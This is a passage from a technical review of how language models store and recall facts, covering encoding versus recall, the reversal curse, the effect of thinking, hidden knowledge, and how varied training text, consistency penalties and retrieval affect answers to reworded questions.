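| Reverse, source wording: which band did Paterson form? | 2 and 5 | 7 and 1 |
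| Reverse, everyday wording | 3 and 5 | 6 and 2 |

This model counts as encoding the fact because it passes at least one of the two passage tests. Without thinking, it passes both direct questions but fails both reverse questions, with grades of 0.29 and 0.38, so it doesn't meet the standard for direct recall. With thinking, it passes all four, which puts the fact in the category "recall with thinking".

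If the model had passed all four without thinking, the category would be "direct recall". If it had failed one even with thinking, the category would be "recall failure". When a model fails both passage tests, the fact is an "encoding failure", unless the model gets the answers right with thinking. Calderon and colleagues call that case "inference without encoding", because the model may have worked out the answer from other facts. For the same reason, they never allow thinking in the passage tests.

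### How much do models store and recall?

The table gives the share of facts in each category, in percent, for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
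| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encoded but couldn't directly recall 33.7 percent of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 25.8 percent. Even with thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 12 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 11 percent. GPT-4.1 recalled more facts directly than either of the two newer OpenAI models. OpenAI trained those two to think before answering, so switching thinking off may worsen their direct recall.

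The test for knowing a fact is also stricter than the test for encoding one, because it requires four successes out of four rather than one out of two. Suppose a model passed every question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent, even though all the questions were equally difficult. GPT-5's results are close to these, with 95 percent of facts encoded and 62 percent known.

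Even on the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 answered both correctly for only 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded. It answered both reverse questions correctly for 74 percent. Its failures in the two directions overlapped very little. If they were unrelated, GPT-5 would pass all four questions for 61 percent of encoded facts, and it actually passed all four for about 65 percent. Whether it could reach a fact therefore depended a great deal on the direction of the question.

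Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13 percent of all facts at 1 billion parameters to 32 percent at 27 billion. But the larger model had encoded five times as many facts, so there were more facts it could fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model encoded, direct recall improved greatly with size, from 6 percent at 1 billion parameters to 24 percent at 4 billion, 37 percent at 12 billion and 47 percent at 27 billion.

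### Rare facts

Earlier researchers usually attributed models' errors on obscure facts to the facts not being stored. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

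So most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare facts were failures of recall. But storage still depended on popularity. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5 percent of the rare facts and 0.5 percent of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. The gap is only five percentage points because both encoding rates were close to 100 percent. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

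### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" might learn to say who Tereshkova was, but not to name the first woman in space.

Swapping the two ends of a sentence isn't always valid, since "Oslo is a city" doesn't mean that any city is Oslo. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal using the inverse relation, so "Paterson formed the band" becomes "the band's founder was Paterson". A reversal test is fair only if the original fact determines the answer to the reverse question.

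Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions in that order and 0.1 percent in the reverse order. When the name came first, the figures were 50.0 and 0.0 percent, and in the reverse order the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Paraphrasing the facts without changing the order did not help the model answer in the reverse order.

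The models of the time could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference. They probably failed to reverse facts learned in training because of the order in which those facts were written. A model trained on a sentence that begins "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" learns to predict the title from the name, but that sentence doesn't train it to predict the name from the title.

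Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. BERT-large correctly answered 86.4 percent of reverse questions about invented celebrities when the hidden parts sometimes included the name that came first. When the researchers never hid that name, accuracy fell to zero. However, left-to-right training may not always cause the failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming it in ordinary left-to-right models by changing only the training data.

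Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the choice of people, because text about Tom Cruise is far more common than text about his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. On WikiProfile, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions was 9 points without thinking and 2 points with it. The two tests use different kinds of facts, so the smaller gap doesn't measure progress since 2023.

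### Recognising an answer from a list

Results from WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions suggest that a model that fails a reverse question has still stored the fact. If a model had no link between Bobby Paterson and the band Love and Money, it should have to guess when the band's name is one of four options. But models did about as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

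An earlier experiment supports the first half of that conclusion but weakens the second. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained several models on Berglund's invented celebrities, then asked them open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy in percent. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which had four options, would score 25.

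| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The second row matches the WikiProfile result. The model almost never produced the right name from a description but usually recognised it in a list. The last row is stranger, because the model could name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when asked an open question but did little better than chance when the right name was among the options.

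Lin and colleagues propose that both results occur because models start from names when recalling facts. Given a list of people, a model can recall what it learned about each one, but only if the name came before the fact in the training text. When the researchers asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, LLaMA 2 13B made a name the subject of that fact in at least 89 percent of cases.

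A model could answer WikiProfile's reverse questions in the same way, by recalling the bassist of each band on the list. This requires the fact to be stored, but only as a one-way association. The list can also help by including wrong options that are easy to eliminate. In the Love and Money question, one wrong option is Friends Again, a band that the question already mentions and so effectively rules out.

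A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still store it as two separate entries rather than one two-way association. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse in models that had overcome the reversal curse and found them far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from some other pairs of facts. Both results are consistent with separate entries, though the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated link could exist.

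### What the phrasing tests can detect

Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that everyday wording was harder than wording close to Wikipedia's. They compared the two wordings for each of the 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct questions, reverse questions and the multiple-choice versions of both. None of the 104 tests showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests.

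This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary rewording makes frontier models fail. In the Love and Money example, the everyday version turns "three former members of Friends Again" into "the three guys from Friends Again". Changes like this made no detectable difference to overall performance. However, the tests compared distributions of results, so they don't show how often a model got a particular fact right in one wording and wrong in the other. Rewording also hardly changed GPT-4.1's average on SimpleQA, although many of its individual answers changed.

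The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction also makes small differences hard to detect. With 104 tests, it requires a p-value of about 0.00009 for a single result to count as significant on its own. If the tests treated the two wordings as independent samples, a model with about 75 percent accuracy would need a gap of roughly 5 percentage points between them to reach that level.

The rewordings were also fairly mild. They kept the names that identify the fact, and the search check had removed facts with ambiguous questions. Because every fact comes with both wordings, researchers could use the existing data to measure how often individual answers change between them. That would test more directly whether a model's knowledge depends on phrasing.

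### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For GPT-5, the figure was 64 percent. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 didn't have this training, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step, which recovered 34 percent for GPT-4.1 and 21 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

This is surprising because questions like where Oasis played their first gig don't require a chain of deductions. The models trained to think became more consistent, getting a larger share of the eight answers right. This suggests that thinking doesn't just make their answers more varied, which would make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. Gemma 3 became less consistent, which fits the luck explanation.

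Another possibility is that models deduce the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely, because thinking recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. The comparison is suggestive, but the group of unencoded facts is small. GPT-5 had only about 100, and these were probably harder in other ways too.

They also report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. But without thinking, the model also missed more rare facts than popular ones. Thinking recovered 55 percent of the missed rare facts and 73 percent of the missed popular ones, so rare facts were still harder to reach.

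### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on short factual questions, with thinking on and off. To see which answers a model could reach, they sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate in every model. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, the rate nearly doubled at some sample sizes.

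One reason was extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so being in thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

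The other reason was that related facts can lead to the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from its thinking, removed statements that gave the answer away, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking off. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it gave the seventh king instead.

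*Thinking to Recall* attributes most of the benefit to these related facts. When a model gives only one answer, though, filler may account for more of the benefit. With real thinking, accuracy averaged 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions. If those averages cover the same questions, filler alone produced about three-quarters of the gain on the first set and almost nine-tenths on the second. Related facts seem to matter more when a model gets many attempts.

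Models can also recall false facts while thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy after thinking that contained a false fact against its accuracy after thinking that contained none, and found a slope of about 0.85. They interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy, but random error in the accuracies after thinking with no false facts would also lower the slope, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the raw gap suggests.

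Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The instruction was unnecessary for mathematics, but it improved the models' recall on factual questions.

### Answers that a model never gives

A model may also store an answer that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge. The paper measures knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that reads its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on outputs.

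For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two right answers and four wrong ones gave eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The probabilities of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and the model's own true-or-false judgements ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though the model never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

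Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's scores were on average 40 percent higher than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The researchers used one wording per question, so another wording might have led the model to generate some of these answers. The result also depends on a trained probe, and Haller and colleagues found that probes become less accurate on unfamiliar text.

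Training can make hard-to-reach answers easier to produce. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models by rewarding correct answers given without reasoning first, and removed any test question about a fact in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Before this training, the models could usually produce the same answers if given 256 attempts, so the training mostly made existing answers more likely. It made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer before training.

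### Does completing a passage show that a model has the fact?

A model might complete a Wikipedia passage because it has memorised the words, the exact-sentence shortcut that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT. Calderon and colleagues accept this and define encoding to include memorisation, so an encoded fact may be only a familiar run of words. The LLaMA model that Zhang and colleagues trained on narrative text had probably learned something like this, since it could answer direct questions about the invented facts but often failed reversed ones.

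The passage could also help a model guess. A text about a Scottish band from the 1980s narrows down the possible bassists, even for a model that never learned who joined. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so most passages don't let a small model guess the answer, but a larger one may guess better. Researchers could estimate the effect of guessing by using passages about events after a model's training ended.

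In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. Among answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. This hint also contains information about the answer, so Sok and colleagues don't take a correction by itself as proof that the model had encoded the fact.

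To separate memory from guessing, the researchers compared right and wrong first tokens that began the same type of answer and that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the right tokens more confidently, even when those tokens weren't among their top choices. This suggests that the models had stored something about the answer, because a hint that only narrowed down a guess wouldn't easily explain the difference. But they could rarely use what they had stored on their own. When the researchers had them try different first letters without telling them the right one, accuracy improved little because the models still preferred their own wrong answers.

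## What makes a model's answers survive rewording?

A model's answers change less with rewording when its training text presents each fact in different words, orders and settings. Training the model to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question also helps, but if consistency is the only goal of that training, the model can learn to give the same wrong answer to all of them. After training, retrieving relevant documents for the model to use makes its answers more consistent, though some still change with the wording.

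### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the classic experiment on varied training text in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They had about 50 templates for each sentence, such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms".

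They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The table gives the average accuracy over the six questions, and how often a simple classifier could identify the start of the employer's name from the model's activations before any of the six facts had appeared in the biography.

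| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) | Employer readable at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41 | 5.5 |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70 | 97.0 |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The model in the first row could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. The classifier could identify the employer from the model's activations, but only at the word just before the employer's name. The facts came in a fixed order, so the employer always followed the same birth date, city, university and subject. The model could therefore predict the employer from those facts without linking it to the person's name, which is all the question supplies. The birth date came directly after the name in every biography, and it was the one fact this model could often give when questioned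 (33 percent).

The correlation between the earlier sentences and Anya Forger's employer is spurious, because changing those sentences wouldn't change who employed her. Reordering the sentences removes this correlation. This explains why reordering helped more than rewording, and why Berglund's 30 paraphrases, which all used the same order, didn't help GPT-3 with reversed questions.

A model doesn't need to see every fact in several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training text from the start gave 86.6 percent accuracy on the other half,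 even with one biography per person.

The models were small and were trained only on tidy biographies, and each fact had only one question. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a statement to answer a question, but not whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

### Rewriting real documents

Ordinary paraphrases help less when larger models learn from real documents. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training data ended. They compared training on the originals, on the originals plus nine paraphrases, and on versions rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Each training setup used the same number of tokens about the documents.

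In the test closest to normal training, OLMo 2 7B's training resumed for 100 steps. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The factual questions ask about something a document states, and the inference questions require the model to work something out from the document.

| Added text | Factual | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents | 37.2 | 42.1 |
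| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites in new genres | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Only rewrites in new genres | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The paraphrases made almost no difference here, while the blog posts, textbook chapters and question sets helped on both tests. Repetition of the answers can't explain this, because the exact answer phrases appeared less often in the rewrites than in the originals. Compared with the model trained on the originals, the model trained only on rewrites was better at recognising the facts but gave the documents' exact phrases a lower probability when completing sentences.

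Paraphrases were more useful when batches were small, meaning the model processed less text at each training step. With small batches, repeating the original documents helped for about 20 exposures, and then performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches contained more general text, which prevented the sharp drop. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit from paraphrases with batches of 96, while another group found that they did harm with batches of 2,048.

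Batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lee's team found paraphrases slightly harmful in a model with 1 billion parameters, but Allen-Zhu and Li's main model had only 124 million and benefited greatly. When it saw a single biography, that model memorised the text without collapsing but couldn't answer questions from it. Changing the sentence order fixed much of that problem.

Developers now rewrite training text at very large scale. The FinePhrase dataset, for example, contains 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). Two common styles are clear prose like Wikipedia's and conversational questions and answers (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) summarises earlier work in which mixing such rewrites with real web text let models learn more from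 the same data and computing power.

The model that does the rewriting needs some skill but not much knowledge. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was too weak to produce useful text. Above that level, a model's strength seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues tried eleven ways of generating the rewrites, and the best results came from the model that had the least knowledge of the documents' subjects.

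It's less clear that rewriting training data at large scale makes answers more consistent, because *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* evaluates the results by average benchmark scores, which don't measure whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

### Varying syntax within a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained OLMo 2 to link sentence templates to relations. They propose varying the syntax within each subject area of the training data so that a template no longer reveals the subject. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this proposal.

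The biographies are only indirect evidence because they all belong to one subject area. Murray and colleagues provided more direct evidence by adding true claims in the same format, which reduced mistakes like the one Tülu 3 made about the lightning rod. However, those questions shared vocabulary as well as grammar.

A proper test would have to use each template in several subject areas. If geography questions came in ten templates that appeared nowhere else, each template would still signal geography. The sentences would also have to state the relation clearly, unlike those in the OLMo 2 experiment.

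### Penalising disagreement

A more direct method is to penalise a model during training whenever paraphrases lead to different answers. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT-base in their ParaRel study. For each pattern n, the model assigns a probability to every possible object of the relation. Call this distribution Qₙ. The penalty for one fact is

L_c = Σ [D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)],

with the sum taken over all pairs of patterns n and m. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

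D(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/R(i)),

summed over the possible objects i. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It also depends on which distribution comes first, so the researchers added both directions.

Suppose a model gives NBC a probability of 0.8 and ABC 0.2 after "originally aired on", but 0.5 each after "premiered on". The two divergences are about 0.193 and 0.223 (in natural logarithms), so the penalty is about 0.416. Training can reduce it by moving either distribution towards the other. If the model gave ABC a probability of 0.9 after both patterns, the penalty would be zero, even though the right answer is NBC.

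To stop the model from drifting in this way, Elazar and colleagues added the ordinary loss for filling in blanks, L_MLM:

L = λL_c + L_MLM,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT-base) | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
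| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency penalty only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Always the commonest answer | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |

When trained with the penalty alone, BERT gave the same answer to reworded prompts much more often, but its answers were correct much less often. Its accuracy fell below that of a program that ignores the subject. Consistency is therefore a poor training target by itself, and it is also a poor measure of knowledge.

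The combined loss did better on every measure, and the improvement carried over to relations the model hadn't trained on. But almost half of the gain in consistency came from further training on the filled-in patterns, without any penalty for disagreement. The training also didn't help with reworded questions from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage. A model can apparently learn to answer ParaRel's patterns consistently without becoming more consistent on other tasks.

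Training a model to fill in carefully chosen blanks can also improve consistency, without a penalty for disagreement. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa further on blanks with only one right answer. For example, they would hide the name of *War Horse*'s director, Steven Spielberg, but not the film's title, because he directed many films. On the same Wikipedia text, this raised ParaRel consistency from 52 to 65 percent, compared with 59 percent for random blanks. With more text and two extra training tasks, consistency reached 67 percent and accuracy rose from 39 to 49 percent. The gains extended to facts that weren't in the added training data. However, today's chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next token, so their developers can't apply this method unchanged.

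### Training on paraphrases that cause failures

Ordinary paraphrases may be too easy to teach a model much. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write difficult paraphrases. The first stage rewarded paraphrases that kept a question's meaning and differed from one another. The second rewarded only those that also made another model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong or inexact answer to a question it had originally answered correctly. Paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 judged to have changed the meaning received no reward.

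The researchers then tried the paraphrases on other models. The table shows how often, in percent, a model failed on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. SimpleQuestions and PopQA are sets of short factual questions.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | PopQA, one paraphrase | PopQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
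| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 73.7 | 37.3 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8 | 71.1 | 36.5 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 17.6 |

GPT-5 was much steadier than the others, but across five paraphrases it failed at least once on a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items it had first answered correctly. Its failures were concentrated in certain questions. If each paraphrase had independently caused a failure 9.9 percent of the time, GPT-5 would have failed at least once on about 41 percent of the questions.

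These rates don't measure the effect of everyday rewording, because the instructions for the paraphrasing model suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The rates also leave out answers that changed from wrong to right.

Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3, which judged the paraphrases, accepted 87 percent of first paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83 percent in a sample of 100 questions. The sample is too small to show that DeepSeek-V3 was too lenient. But GPT-5 failed on only 6.2 percent of single paraphrases in that test, so a few misjudged paraphrases could account for much of its failure rate.

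The training mainly made a small model as good as a large one at writing difficult paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 45.5 percent of single paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions from the trained model, and on 50.8 percent of those from DeepSeek-V3, which was simply prompted to write them. With five attempts, the failure rates were almost equal.

To see whether such paraphrases are useful for training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased SimpleQuestions items with their correct answers. They tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each new question. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in percent.

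| Questions and source of test paraphrases | Average paraphrase | Every paraphrase | At least one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

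The fine-tuned model could answer slightly fewer questions in at least one wording, but it was far more reliable on those it could answer. In the first row, the share of these questions that it got right in every wording rose from 16 to 48 percent. The improvement also appeared on PopQA and with paraphrases from another model, so Qwen3-8B hadn't just learned one paraphraser's style.

Yu and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the original Qwen3-8B, but not with one fine-tuned on plain paraphrases or on the unchanged questions, so it is unclear whether the paraphrases had to be difficult. Practice with short factual questions might have produced some of the improvement.

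### A repair guided by the model's internals

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, analyzed the internals of MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to decide where to repair it. For one chest X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask about fluid around the lungs.

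The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 17 had an activation of 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. Removing that difference changed the second answer to yes and reversed 28 percent of the shift in the model's preference. Doing the same with ten random features reversed 8 percent on average.

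This is causal evidence, but it comes from a single pair of questions. The feature's meaning is also uncertain. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it separates questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out. Both questions about the fluid ask whether it is present, yet the feature was active for only one.

They then fine-tuned the layers around the feature, 15 to 19, by training small added weight matrices on 500 pairs of paraphrased questions. Like Elazar's team, they penalized a two-way divergence between the answers to paraphrases. With that penalty alone, the model learned to say yes to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. So they also penalized wrong answers, which requires questions with known answers.

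With both penalties, the model changed its answer on 7 of 158 test questions (4.4 percent), down from 23 (14.6 percent). It answered 130 correctly, compared with 133 before. On X-rays from a different collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

The model's preference between yes and no varied even less between paraphrases when the researchers fine-tuned the first 11 layers instead of the layers the analysis had identified. They suggest that changing the early layers stops the sensitivity before it develops. Knowing where a difference appears inside a model may therefore be a useful starting point, but researchers still need to test other layers.

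### Looking the answer up

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents along with the question, which avoids retraining it. Hagström and colleagues tested this on ParaRel* with Atlas, a small model from 2022 that searches Wikipedia and reads 20 passages before answering. They also controlled which passages it read. The table shows the results, in percent, for the version with 330 million parameters.

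| Passages | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 60 | 24 |
| A new search for each wording | 80 | 74 | 42 |
| The same relevant passages for every wording | 80 | 79 | 48 |
| The same passages about another subject | 42 | 61 | 23 |

The search results depended somewhat on the wording, and two phrasings of a question shared only about half of their passages. Giving the model identical passages for both phrasings raised consistency by another five points, but only if the passages were relevant. A real system would have trouble doing this, because it would first have to recognise that the two questions mean the same thing.

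Even with the same relevant passages, 21 percent of answer pairs disagreed. Some of these disagreements come from the test, which counts Glasgow and Scotland as different birthplaces, for example, though both can be true. Awkward sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" also lowered consistency. In other cases, the model chose an answer that appeared less often in the passages than other possible answers.

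A current model would probably make better use of the passages, since passive wording hardly affected GPT-5.4 in Gu and Chen's test. If so, the main remaining errors would come from searches that miss the relevant page and from pages that are wrong. Retrieval also requires the system to search a collection of documents and process thousands of extra words for every question. Thinking before answering also produces extra text, but it needs no outside documents.

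### Asking in several ways

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question in several phrasings and compare the answers. Running five phrasings takes about five times as much computation as running one, plus the work of writing them and deciding which answers match.

The simplest way to use several phrasings of a question is to take the most common answer. If a model were right 70 percent of the time on each phrasing, and its errors were independent, the majority of five answers would be right 84 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and scoring GPT-4.1 by its most common grade across phrasings barely changed its accuracy on SimpleQA. Voting on the answers themselves might do slightly better, because a right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from each other.

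A model whose answers change with the wording often still answers at least one version of the question correctly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 percent of the SimpleQuestions items correctly in at least one of DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, about twice its average accuracy. It is hard to tell which answer is the correct one, but a source outside the model, such as a retrieved document, could settle that.

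Disagreement is more useful as a warning. If a model names two different birthplaces for one person, at least one answer is wrong or less precise than the other. Agreement is also some evidence of accuracy, since Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large's accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated (0.82). But accepting only unanimous answers would have discarded about a third of the correct answers GPT-4.1 gave to SimpleQA questions in their original wording.

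Comparing phrasings also can't catch an error that doesn't depend on the wording, such as BERT-large's answer that Microsoft created Yahoo! Messenger.
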